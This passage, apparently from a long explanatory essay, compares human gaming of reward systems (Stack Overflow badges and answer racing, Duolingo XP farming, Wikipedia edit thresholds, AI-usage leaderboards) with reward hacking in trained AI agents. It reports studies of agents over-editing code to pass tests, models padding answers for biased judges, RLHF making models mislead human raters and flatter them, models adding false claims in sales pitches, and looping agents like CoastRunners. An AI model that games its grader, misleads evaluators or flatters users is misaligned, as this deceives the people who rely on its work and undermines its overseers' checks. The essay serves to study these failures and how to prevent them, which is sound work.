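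| Median size of a revision | 147 characters (under 10 a day) | 17 characters (100 or more) |
| Share that another user rolled back | 0.2% (exactly 1 a day) | 1.2% (more than 50) |

A rollback restores the earlier version of a post, usually because someone thinks the revision made it worse. The sixfold increase suggests that people get careless when they revise in bulk. However, nearly 99 percent of these revisions still survived, and small corrections can be useful. The comparison is also between busy and quiet days, so it includes people tidying up old answers with no badge in mind. Some revision for badges is gaming, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

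### Pass/fail rewards for agents

Coding agents often train on a threshold too. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise, which *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a standard recipe for training software agents. A clean repair and a sprawling rewrite get the same reward if both pass, so the reward does not train the agent to prefer the clean repair. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats such a reward as faithful only when passing the tests means achieving what the task was meant to achieve.

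Code written by AI agents often passes automated tests without being good enough to merge. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a study in which four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The estimate allows for strict reviewing, since the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of a set of human patches that the projects had merged. Some of the agents' patches had poor style, and others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. The agents had only one attempt each, and they dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. The study also didn't test whether training on pass/fail rewards caused these faults.

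In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to repair programs that each contained one faulty line, and rewarded them only for passing the tests. The smallest model's pass rate on new problems rose from 36.5 to 55.1 percent. But it still changed 13.8 lines per repair, compared with 15.3 before training, and the share of its edits that were necessary fell from 36 to 30 percent. When given correct programs to debug, it left only 19 percent of them unchanged, down from 31 percent before training.

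Zhan and colleagues conclude that rewarding tests alone teaches models to edit more. Their results on new problems only partly support this, since two of the three models made slightly smaller edits after training. The evidence that training made models more likely to tamper with correct code is stronger, because the effect appeared in all three. When the researchers added a reward for necessary edits, the smallest model changed 3.0 lines per repair and passed just as many tests.

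Developers have to add such rewards carefully. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes a model that learned to produce empty code or comments when its training rewarded only quality. Partial credit for each test passed doesn't solve the problem either. It distinguishes between failing programs, but every program that passes all the tests still gets the same reward. Xu and colleagues also point out that a hundred trivial tests can outweigh one difficult one.

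### Do agents stop after the award?

People who work up to a badge and then stop can see a counter, find the work burdensome, and earn the badge only once. Usually, none of these conditions holds for an agent trained on pass/fail tests. The tests may be hidden, as they are in SWE-bench, a widely used set of software problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the model gets only a description of the issue and the existing code, so it can't know when it has done just enough to pass. Extra work carries no penalty unless the developers add one. Each attempt can also earn a new reward, so there is no last badge after which more effort earns nothing.

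Current agents seem more prone to doing too much than too little. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested agents on issues that someone had already fixed, and even strong agents frequently changed the code anyway. Telling the agents that they could do nothing helped, but then they too often left partly fixed code alone.

Developers can give an agent a reason to stop by penalizing extra work, which people already have a reason to avoid. In one training stage described in *ExecCritic* (2026), an agent learns to write tests, and a successful attempt loses half its reward if it takes over eight turns more than the shortest attempt that scored as well. In principle, developers could also reproduce steering in full. The user in Anderson and colleagues' model solves a Markov decision process, the mathematical framework behind most reinforcement learning, so an agent trained on the same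 utility should learn to speed up before the badge and slow down after it. But none of these studies reports an agent doing so.

### Looking for steering in agents

Anyone who looks for it will have to avoid the phantom effect. Suppose a coding agent edits a program in batches and runs the tests after each batch. Half its batches contain one edit and half contain nine, at random, for an average of five. Every edit has the same small chance of fixing the bug. A batch of nine is about nine times as likely to contain the fix, so the batch that fixes the bug averages 8.2 edits. If a researcher collects only the successful runs and lines them up by the moment they passed, the agent will seem to make more edits just before success and then stop, even though its batch sizes were random throughout and the runs end at success because the researcher cut them there.

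The remedies are the same as for badges. Researchers can align runs at a point chosen in advance, include failed runs, and check whether an arbitrary threshold produces the same bump. They can also simulate an agent whose behaviour stays constant and see how much of the pattern still appears.

On present evidence, trained agents don't work up to a reward and then stop, but they do partly share people's neglect of quality that the threshold doesn't measure. A hurried editor and a coding agent both exploit a grader that doesn't distinguish good work from work that merely meets its criteria. The editor does so to save effort, while the agent often does more than it needs to. A higher badge might keep the editor working, as Hoernle and colleagues suggest for strong steerers, but the agent needs a grader that identifies which of its changes were necessary.

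## Racing to answer first

Users can work towards a badge at their own pace, but they have a reason to hurry if they want upvotes on an answer, because other people may be answering the same question. The first adequate answer tends to collect more votes than a better one that arrives later, which Stack Overflow's users call the "fastest gun in the West" problem.

### How an early answer gets ahead

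The problem comes from how the site displays answers. Joel on Software's *Stack Overflow Launches* (2008) explained that, at launch, the site sorted answers by votes rather than time, with the asker's accepted answer first. The company has since changed the order, but votes still affect it. Sorting by votes is meant to bring the best answers to the top quickly, but it also means that an early vote brings an answer more readers by moving it up the page.

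Suppose a question gets a short, correct answer after two minutes and a better one after twelve. Five people visit in between, and one upvotes the only answer there. That vote keeps the short answer on top when the better one arrives. Thirty more people visit and read the top answer, and one in five upvotes it, adding six votes. Only twelve of them read on to the second answer, and one in three upvotes it, adding four. The short answer wins seven votes to four, even though people who read the better answer were more likely to upvote it.

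An impatient asker makes this worse by accepting the first answer that works and never coming back.

The obvious response is to post a short answer at once and improve it afterwards. Users were already discussing this on 11 September 2008, four days before the launch announcement, according to the comments on Meta Stack Exchange's *Fastest Gun in the West Problem*. One said he did this, but had only five minutes after submitting to improve the answer. (Edits made within those five minutes leave no separate entry in the post's history.) Another just kept editing. A comment from 2023 quotes a user who quickly posts a short answer to "mark" the question and discourage similar answers.

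Posting a short answer first isn't gaming if the author comes back to finish it, since the asker gets a usable answer early and a good one soon after. One commenter posted short answers because he was on his phone, then added code and references when he got to a computer. Posting a stub to keep rivals away and never expanding it is gaming, because it wins votes partly by discouraging others from writing a better answer.

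### What it costs to answer second

In the Meta Stack Exchange post *How big is the Fastest Gun in the West bias?*, Jon Ericson tried to measure the advantage of answering first. He took every question with exactly two answers, neither with a negative score, and subtracted the second answer's score from the first's.

| Time between the two answers | First answer's average lead, in votes |
|---|---|
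| 1 to 5 minutes | 0.43 |
| Up to a month | about 0.25 |
| Any length | 0.47 |
| Any length, questions with 1,000 views or fewer | 0.35 |

The lead appeared even when the answers were less than a minute apart. It peaked at a gap of about two minutes and had mostly disappeared by half an hour, though the data are noisy beyond that.

This is odd if the first answer's advantage comes only from being on the page longer, since a half-hour head start should then be worth more than a two-minute one. People who answer half an hour later have probably seen the first answer and post only if they have something to add, whereas two people typing at the same time often write much the same thing, which makes the second answer redundant. The lead is bigger again when all gaps are included, probably because some answers came years late, after most of the question's readers had visited.

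Ericson's main assumption is that first answers are no better than second ones, though he doubts it himself. Good programmers may read code faster, remember more and type faster, so part of the 0.43 may be a reward for skill rather than speed. His sample also tends to overstate the reward for speed. A rushed answer that misreads the question often ends up with a negative score or gets deleted, and either removes the question from the comparison, leaving the fast answers that turned out all right. On the other hand, the sample also leaves out questions with three or more answers, where the race may be fiercest.

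Taken at face value, the lead is small enough for a careful answer to overcome. Suppose a user can post a quick answer and come first, or spend a few more minutes and come second. At 10 points per upvote, she earns 4.3 fewer points on average by coming second. She makes up the difference if the extra care brings in one more upvote for every 2.3 answers she writes. If a rival would beat her only half the time, one more upvote for every 4.7 answers is enough.

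For a user who only wants points, the time an answer takes matters far more than whether it comes first. Suppose a quick answer takes four minutes and a careful one takes twelve, and that an answer gets 1.43 upvotes on average if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. In twelve minutes, the user can write three quick answers, which earn 4.29 upvotes on average if they all come first. One careful answer that comes second would need 3.29 more upvotes than average to match that. Losing first place accounts for only 0.43 of that gap, and writing one answer instead of three accounts for the other 2.86. With these numbers, the user would earn more by rushing even when nobody else is answering, as long as new questions keep coming in.

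*Quick Trigger on Stack Overflow* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2015) found that 92 percent of members had more slow answers than rapid ones, but this may partly reflect how the study defined "rapid". It set the threshold with an 80–20 rule. If this means that the fastest fifth of answers counted as rapid, most members were bound to have more slow answers than rapid ones. Someone who wrote five answers, each with a one-in-five chance of being rapid, would have a slow majority 94 percent of the time.

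Their other results are more useful. They found no direct relationship between speed and acceptance, and the groups they compared differed by only two percentage points. So hurrying doesn't seem to help earn the 15 points for an accepted answer, though it may still affect votes. Members also answered questions with different topic tags when they answered rapidly. That may be because fast answerers pick easy questions, or because people answer faster on the subjects they know best. The researchers left measures of quality to future work and describe their dataset as not big.

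### When people race and when they wait

Rewarding only one answer doesn't always make people race to post first. In *Designing Incentives for Online Question and Answer Forums* (2009), Jain, Chen and Parkes modelled Yahoo! Answers, where the asker picked one best answer and its author got 10 points. In the model, each person has one piece of information and chooses a round to post it in. The asker closes the question once the value of everything she has read passes a threshold that the answerers can't see. She gives the points to someone who answered in the last round, because that person can combine their own information with everything already posted. If several people answered in that round, she picks one at random.

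The value of $i$ pieces of information is $v(i)$. The threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $v(n)$, so the chance that $i$ pieces satisfy the asker is $v(i)/v(n)$.

With two people and two rounds, the best time to post depends on $s = v(1)/v(2)$, the share of the total value that one piece provides. If both people post in the same round, each wins half the time. If one posts in the first round and the other waits, the early one wins with probability $s$ and the late one with probability $1-s$. So going early beats a tie when $s$ is above one half, and waiting beats a tie when $s$ is below one half.

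Jain and colleagues give an example of each. Someone asking where to have lunch in Times Square can only eat in one place, so a second restaurant adds little to the first, which makes the answers substitutes. If one name provides 80 percent of the value of two, a person who answers alone in the first round wins 80 percent of the time, so each person does better by answering right away. Someone planning a day in Boston gets more from a historic walk and a place to eat along it together than from the two tips separately, which makes the answers complements. If one tip provides only 30 percent of the value, the person who waits wins 70 percent of the time.

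The result holds for any number of people. When each new piece is worth less than the last, the only stable outcome in which nobody randomises is for everyone to answer in the first round. When each is worth more, everyone waits until the final round, the worst outcome for the asker.

There is some evidence that later answers win. Jain and colleagues cite a study of Knowledge-iN, a South Korean site. Askers in its C++ section could choose more than one best answer, and they chose the last answer 69 percent of the time and the next-to-last 51 percent. But an asker who gets what she needs stops looking, so the last answer has an advantage even if it doesn't build on the others.

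Many programming questions have one known fix, which makes the answers substitutes, so the model predicts the rush that Stack Overflow's users complain about. But it leaves out their main complaint, that rushing makes answers worse. In the model, answering takes no effort and hurrying doesn't degrade anyone's information, so the efficient outcome is for everyone to answer immediately. The model also has no votes that build up over time, so people hurry only because the question might close.

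Rewarding several answers instead of one doesn't solve the timing problem for every question. Suppose ten people could answer. If each piece of information is worth twice the one before, the asker has to reward at least six people before answering at once becomes stable. But if each piece is worth half the one before, rewarding more than five makes it stable for everybody to wait, so no single number works for both cases. Jain and colleagues also consider rewarding people in proportion to the value they add, which works better, but the asker would have to quantify how much each round of answers helped her.

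### After ChatGPT

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a user who answered a programming question within two minutes usually had to know the subject, which is why Ericson worried that his fast answerers might simply be more skilled. After the release, anybody could produce a fluent answer in seconds, so speed was no longer evidence of skill.

Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators banned AI-written posts on 5 December. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), people were posting thousands of answers that looked like they might be good but were often wrong, and an expert frequently had to read them in detail to find out. These answers had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who look after quality. Chatbots let people post answers faster than they could type them, but reviewing was as slow as before.

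The moderators chose to act against users as well as individual posts, so users can face sanctions for AI-written posts that would otherwise be acceptable. The site's help page, Stack Overflow's *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, warns that users will probably lose such posts and any reputation earned from them, and that repeat offenders may be suspended. The moderators introduced the ban as a temporary measure, but it was still in force in July 2026, and it covers using AI to reword answers as well as to write them. The company itself, however, has experimented with AI answers. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes its trial of an AI answer assistant on its wider network of sites, to which users responded mostly negatively.

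By 2026 there were far fewer questions to race to answer. Users asked 207,169 questions in March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 969 in September 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*. That is a drop from about 280 questions an hour to little more than one. The monthly count had already fallen to 109,120 in the month ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT did not start the decline, though the steepest part came afterwards. These figures exclude deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably steeper.

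The easy questions may have gone first. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's 2026 survey, in which 64 percent of developers said they visited less often for simple questions, and developers also reported asking more advanced ones. Fewer than fifteen new questions now arrive in an hour, so a user can no longer write fifteen quick answers in that time. Some of the best competitors have also left. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors over 17 months, which found that high-reputation users were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

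In June 2026 the company opened Stack Overflow for Agents, a separate site with different rewards where AI agents post problems and solutions for one another. Agents earn reputation by testing others' posts and reporting whether the solutions worked, and they earn none for posting (Stack Overflow, 2026). The company reasons that plausible answers have become easy to produce but are still hard to check. The site also shows how far the reports agree and doesn't pick out a single official answer. An agent therefore gains little by posting first. It might still gain by confirming other agents' posts without really testing them, but the site is too new for anyone to know how common that will be.

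### Do trained agents race?

In the fastest-gun effect, people compete to answer first, and voters reward answers after a quick look without checking them. AI training usually rewards answers in the same way, but without the race to be first.

A grader in training normally receives finished attempts. It may compare them with each other, but an attempt that took two seconds has no head start over one that took two minutes, because early attempts don't collect votes or deter later ones. Developers sometimes penalise extra steps, which makes an agent faster, but the agent is then saving effort rather than trying to beat a rival. The 55-second median time to a first comment on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, suggests that deployed agents can be quick, but it doesn't show that they are racing each other.

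The second part matters more, because developers often use graders that respond to how an answer looks. Many now use a language model as the judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had such judges compare two similar answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65 percent of cases, and when its verdict changed, it usually favoured whichever answer came first, a tendency called position bias. The researchers also padded answers by repeating their points in different words. GPT-4 preferred the padded version 9 percent of the time, while two weaker judges did so 91 percent of the time. These models are all old now, and the gap between them suggests that better judges are harder to fool with padding.

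Position bias and length bias affect training differently. A Stack Overflow user can get a better position by posting early, but an agent in training normally can't choose whether the judge reads its answer first or second. It therefore can't learn to exploit position bias, which mostly adds noise. Developers can reduce that noise by running each comparison in both orders. An agent controls the length of its answers, however, so it can learn to exploit a judge that favours long ones, as it can with a reward model.

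Human raters have similar weaknesses, such as favoring answers that flatter them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined people's choices between pairs of AI answers and found that agreeing with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Training on those choices can reward a model for agreeing with people even when they are wrong, whether or not anyone is in a hurry.

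*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was right. Training on human approval made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. This is the closest result to what happens when Stack Overflow voters upvote code without running it.

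### Models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, added competition between messages. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and picked one. One training method used only the message that the majority preferred. The other also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

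Training usually made the messages more popular. It also increased harmful content, such as false claims about a product, in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. In one case the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, the trained model wrote in a post that a bombing had killed 80 people, although the news article reported at least 78 deaths.

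The relative increases look large because the starting rates were low. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189 percent, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts. Llama's fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent over the same training, even though its posts became more popular. The share of Qwen's sales pitches with false claims rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent under the simpler method, or from about nine pitches to fifteen out of 1,024, but its win rate against the untrained model barely changed. If the false claims didn't help sell the product, they are hard to call an exploit and may have been a side effect of more enthusiastic writing.

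The simulated audience might also have tastes that real people don't share. El and Zou checked this in one case by showing people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, so the training also made the descriptions more appealing to human readers, at least for shopping. The comparison didn't test whether people preferred them because of the false claims.

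These models had competitors, but both messages reached the audience at the same time. The models learned to exploit an audience that couldn't check the facts. They would have the same opportunity if they had no rival and the audience gave a score out of ten instead.

Nobody in these studies observed a trained agent racing to answer first, as people do, and ordinary training doesn't reward it. A developer could create the incentive by rewarding only the first of several agents to submit an acceptable answer. Jain and colleagues' distinction between substitutes and complements would then be a sensible guide to how the agents might behave.

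Racing to answer first partly resembles an AI agent winning over a grader that judges by appearance. Neither a voter who skims an answer nor a grader that rewards length establishes whether the answer is right. But a person in a race has little time and posts something short, while an agent can add words with almost no effort and tends to write too much. Hiding vote counts for the first hour would slow the race between people but wouldn't affect the agent, whose grader needs a way to check the answer.

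## Farming points with cheap, repeated actions

A user farms points by repeating an easy action that earns points each time. Unlike a race to answer first, this takes only time and doesn't require rivals. Farming is worthwhile when the action earns more points for the same effort than anything more useful, and when the points don't fall with repetition. In the earlier example, an hour of twenty trivial edits earned 40 points and a careful answer earned 35. If the last ten edits earned only 1 point each, the hour of editing would earn 30 points, and the user would earn more by writing the answer.

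### Trivial edits on Stack Overflow

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues list "edit gaming" among six kinds of reputation fraud that Stack Overflow's users discuss. They quote a complaint that many people were "making small and meaningless changes for the reputation", at 2 points per approved edit. They also write that users lose 2 points for a rejected edit, but Wang and colleagues' list of reputation events doesn't include this penalty. Without the penalty, users who submit trivial edits gain points if any are approved, whereas with it they gain points only if reviewers approve more than half.

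According to Stack Overflow's *What's reputation*, a user can earn at most 1,000 points from suggested edits, and these points count towards a daily maximum of 200. A user who earns points only this way can reach the 1,000-point limit in five days, with 500 approved edits. That is half the reputation needed to edit without review. At two reviewers per edit, it takes about 1,000 reviews by other people.

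A reply in *How much reputation can I gain for a significant helpful contribution* argues that 2 points is too little to motivate anyone much. That seems right for established users, who get 10 points from one upvote. It is less convincing for a newcomer with 15 points, who may find it easier to fix a typo than to answer a question.

Edits also earn the same 2 points whatever their value, so a substantive edit earns no more than a changed comma. Shanto and colleagues cite a study in which each substantive edit by another user was associated with a 181 percent increase in upvotes for questions and a 119 percent increase for answers. The edits probably didn't cause all of that increase, because busy questions attract more edits.

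It isn't clear how many trivial edits people make for the points. *Automatic Prediction of Rejected Edits in Stack Overflow* (2022) examined 764 edits that other users had rolled back, for reasons that included needless formatting and added text that did little or nothing for the post. Users with low reputation had more of their edits rejected. This could reflect farming, since they are the ones who earn points for editing, or inexperience, since they are the least familiar with the guidelines. Stack Overflow evidently took abuse seriously, since it rewrote its standard reasons for rejecting edits to cover "outright abuse" (*New editing badges and enhancements to suggested edits*, 2014).

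### Experience points on Duolingo

Duolingo awards experience points, or XP, for completing lessons. Each week it puts users into groups of 30 and ranks them by the XP they earn. The highest scorers move up a league and the lowest move down.

The most detailed study of XP farming is *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*, by Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues (2022). They searched Duolingo's forums for 29 keywords, such as "streak", "leaderboard" and "cheat", and collected 357 posts and 30,618 comments from June 2012 to July 2021. They then interviewed 15 users from around the world who said they had misused the app's rewards. Besides farming, their category of misuse includes bingeing on lessons without taking anything in, and cheating, such as running bots that complete lessons.

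Forum users and interviewees described losing confidence and interest in learning, as well as stress, guilt and sore wrists. One interviewee had spent many nights farming XP and came to see real learning as "an obstacle to my success in gamification". Another had cheated his way up the leaderboard and got most answers wrong when he stopped.

Competition was the most common reason people gave for misuse. Others treated the app purely as a game, wanted to get back at the company, or felt unable to stop. Some assumed that everyone above them was cheating and joined in. Many blamed the design of the leagues. One user complained of dropping out of the top league despite scoring 800 XP that week. Duolingo calls a goal of 50 XP a day "extreme", but a learner who met it every day would earn only 350 XP a week. To stay in the top league, she would have to do far more than the app recommended or find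 XP that took less effort.

The study is good evidence of how farming happens and how it feels, but weak evidence of how common or harmful it is. Hadi Mogavi and colleagues report that about 21 percent of the complaints in their forum data concerned misuse, but they had searched for words like "misuse" and "cheat". They also recruited only interviewees who had misused the app, and did not test how much those people had learned. Someone might start farming because they are already losing interest in French, rather than lose interest because of farming.

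The newsletter Links (2022) describes one user who had finished in the top league 90 weeks in a row. He switched between nine languages to find the exercises that gave the most XP, and preferred those he could repeat quickly with little risk of error. He also left dozens of lessons almost complete so he could finish them in a burst when he needed XP. He paid for a subscription, which gave him unlimited access to some high-value exercises, and argued that a public company needs its users to spend more.

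He had a point. Farming doesn't help people learn, but Duolingo also wants people to use the app and pay for it, and its chief executive has described several of these features to shareholders as ways to raise revenue and engagement. Still, the company responded to farming by adding waiting times between rounds of high-value exercises, which users noticed in late 2022. The waits lower the XP a farmer can earn in an hour without changing the reward for each exercise.

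Users in Hadi Mogavi and colleagues' study proposed a more direct remedy, awarding less XP for old lessons. If a lesson gave 10 XP the first time and half the previous amount on each repetition, nobody could earn more than 20 XP from it.

### Edits to reach a threshold on Wikipedia

Wikipedia grants some editing access by counting edits, though it doesn't award points for them. On the English Wikipedia, an account generally becomes "extended confirmed" after 500 edits and 30 days. It can then edit some of the most contentious articles, including those on the Arab–Israeli conflict. A user who wants to join such a dispute can reach 500 edits by repeatedly adding and removing spaces, or by making hundreds of tiny changes to articles she doesn't care about.

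Wikipedia's guideline on gaming the system covers this behaviour, and administrators can withdraw the access. The rule suggests that editors have met the problem, but it is little evidence of how often. Hacktoberfest, which offered programmers a T-shirt for a few contributions to open-source software, attracted low-value contributions in much the same way.

A user who edits to reach the 500-edit threshold gains far more from the 500th edit than from the 501st, so she has a reason to stop there, just as someone who has earned a badge does. The 30-day wait protects the articles differently from the edit count, because nobody can shorten it by working harder.

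### AI-usage leaderboards

By 2026 some technology companies were ranking employees by how much AI they used. They usually counted tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process and generate. Running up the count became known as tokenmaxxing.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard of token use called Claudeonomics, named after Anthropic's model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 employees and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). In one 30-day period, employees used more than 60 trillion tokens. The top user accounted for about 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average per employee. Some people left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard's creator took it down two days after the press reported on it, and gave the leak of its data as the reason, not the gaming.

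Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. But that doesn't show that a colleague would become more productive by using more tokens. By June, Meta was reportedly limiting what its staff spent on AI (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) describes a wider retreat from heavy AI use as companies' costs rose without a similar rise in productivity.

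Amazon's leaderboard, Kirorank, scored activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that some staff were running agents on meaningless tasks to climb the leaderboard. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but that several suspected managers were watching anyway. Amazon shut Kirorank down on 29 May. The company said that employees had built it, that it was still in beta, and that only some staff had used it, according to *‘We may be flying blind’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The accounts of gaming come from unnamed employees, and nobody has published how many took part.

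Stack Overflow users have to make each trivial edit themselves, whereas an Amazon employee could start an agent and leave it running. Effort therefore hardly limited the farming at Amazon, and the company paid for the computing.

Amazon still tracks how much its employees use AI. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company published new guidance for software engineers, which called token counts and similar measures "deeply flawed" but said they still correlated well with results. Amazon warns against turning these measures into targets. It tells managers to look at teams in the 10th percentile of AI use to find out why they use so little, and at teams in the 90th to see whether heavy use is producing more work. If engineers find that AI doesn't help, Amazon will treat this as "a finding, not a failing" and asks them to document the reasons.

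Checking heavy users against their output is a sensible way to catch farming, because agents run for no purpose raise token counts without delivering anything. But it works only if the measure of output is harder to inflate than the token count. Amazon also counts code changes and reviews, which an agent can produce in bulk. The correlation Amazon relies on could also weaken if engineers come to believe their careers depend on the metrics. The guidance describes the metrics as appropriate to use when thinking about careers. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) notes that the guidance doesn't specify whether formal reviews or promotions take them into account.

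Amazon also has a target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week. This is easier to meet than climbing a leaderboard, since one trivial request a week is enough, but it does little to encourage farming because a developer's further requests that week add nothing to the figure. A newer measure, which Tilo calls normalised deployments, tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. That is closer to what the company wants, provided someone can judge which code is useful.

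### Reward loops

Trained agents also farm points. In the best-known case, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described in 2016 an agent trained on the video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish a boat race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 percent higher than human players on average.

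In an older case, from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. They didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

Language models also farm points in a simple enough environment. Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on the boat race in which GPT-5-mini had stepped back and forth between two cells. Before training, the Qwen models scored poorly on both the observed and hidden rewards. After training, they too went back and forth over a single arrow tile. For the two larger models, the observed reward rose to about 22 and the hidden reward ended near 0, although the largest model's run stopped before the results had fully settled.

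The scoring explains why. In the original version of this world, entering an arrow tile in the right direction earns 3 points and every step loses 1. Stepping onto an arrow and back off it therefore earns 1 point in two steps. A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. Both earn half a point per step, or 25 points over a run of 50 steps. GPT-5-mini may have scored lower partly because it started late. In the run that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, it began looping only after step 36.

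The loop only ties with racing in this world, but it is much easier to find. The models found it immediately and, according to Çağatan and Zhao, never tried full laps, so training could not reinforce them. A standard bonus for varied behaviour didn't help, and increasing it tenfold made the models' output incoherent.

Language models can do something similar when developers reward individual steps of reasoning. In 2024, Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues trained models on maths problems using a second model that scored each step. The trained models learned to repeat correct but unnecessary steps because each one earned a reward. Much like a trivial edit, each repeated step would pass a check on its own but adds nothing to the solution.

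Models can learn to pad their answers even when the extra words earn no reward, so not all padding is farming. In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues traced some of the growth in the length of models' answers to a widely used training formula, which divides the correction for each answer by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth as much correction per token as one of 100 tokens, so training made wrong answers longer.

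### When a loop pays

Suppose one trip round a loop takes $L$ steps and earns the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_L$. Training often counts later rewards for less, multiplying each by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. One trip is then worth

$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{L}\gamma^{k-1}r_k$$

and repeating it forever is worth $S+\gamma^L S+\gamma^{2L}S+\dots$, which adds up to $S/(1-\gamma^L)$. The loop pays if

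$$\frac{S}{1-\gamma^{L}}>V$$

where $V$ is the value of the best way of leaving. For a person, we would subtract the effort from each reward, so boredom alone can make $S$ negative.

Suppose an agent moves through three states, A, B and C, towards a finish worth 10 points, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 point for each step closer. From C, the agent can finish or go back to A, and as with the bicycle, going back carries no penalty. Each loop takes three steps and earns 2 points. With no discounting and a limit of 30 steps, looping ten times earns 20 points, while going straight to the finish earns 13: 3 in bonuses and 10 for finishing. An agent that plans well earns 31 by looping nine times and then using the last three steps to finish.

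Discounting makes the agent value later rewards less. With $\gamma=0.9$, looping forever is worth about 7.0 and finishing immediately is worth about 10.8, so the agent finishes. With $\gamma=0.99$, looping is worth about 67 and finishing about 12.8, so it loops. Looping becomes worth more than finishing when $\gamma$ reaches about 0.94.

Penalizing each step discourages looping, but it can also encourage quitting. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's worlds, an agent has to cross an island without falling into the water, and every step carries a penalty of 1. The smaller models learned to head for the water, which ended the run and stopped the penalties. They had apparently misidentified the water as the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because drowning early led to a smaller total penalty than wandering around.

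### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add bonuses without creating a reason to loop. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the bonus is the difference between the two potentials. Going from A to B to C and back to A earns

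$$[\Phi(B)-\Phi(A)]+[\Phi(C)-\Phi(B)]+[\Phi(A)-\Phi(C)]=0$$

In any closed loop, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the loop earns nothing. In the example, the potential could be minus the number of steps left, which gives −3 at A, −2 at B, −1 at C and 0 at the finish. Each step forward still earns 1, but going back from C to A now loses 2.

| | Bonus for progress only | Bonus from a potential |
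|---|---|---|
| A to B | +1 | +1 |
| B to C | +1 | +1 |
| C to the finish (bonus only) | +1 | +1 |
| C back to A | 0 | −2 |
| One loop | +2 | 0 |
| Ten loops, never finishing | 20 | 0 |
| Finishing immediately | 13 | 13 |
| Nine loops, then finishing | 31 | 13 |

With discounting, a loop may earn a small bonus, but this doesn't affect what the agent should do. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, looping forever from A collects bonuses worth 3 in total, and so does going straight to the finish. The only difference is the reward for finishing, which is worth 8.1 after the delay. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such bonuses never change which policies are best, and that any other form of bonus based on the agent's moves will mislead it in some environment.

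Potential-based shaping protects the agent only from bad bonuses and can't repair a bad main reward. In CoastRunners the points for targets were the main reward, so adding a potential would have left the lagoon as attractive as before. The designers would first have had to reward finishing the race.

They would also have to base the potential on the right state. A boat that completes a lap is back where it started, so a potential based only on its position would give no net reward for racing either. The potential would have to track net progress, which rises with every lap and falls when the boat goes backwards.

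Gao and colleagues applied a similar idea to reasoning steps. One of their corrections bases the reward on the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps instead of the scores themselves. Most of the terms then cancel when the rewards are summed, so repeating good steps can't raise the total indefinitely.

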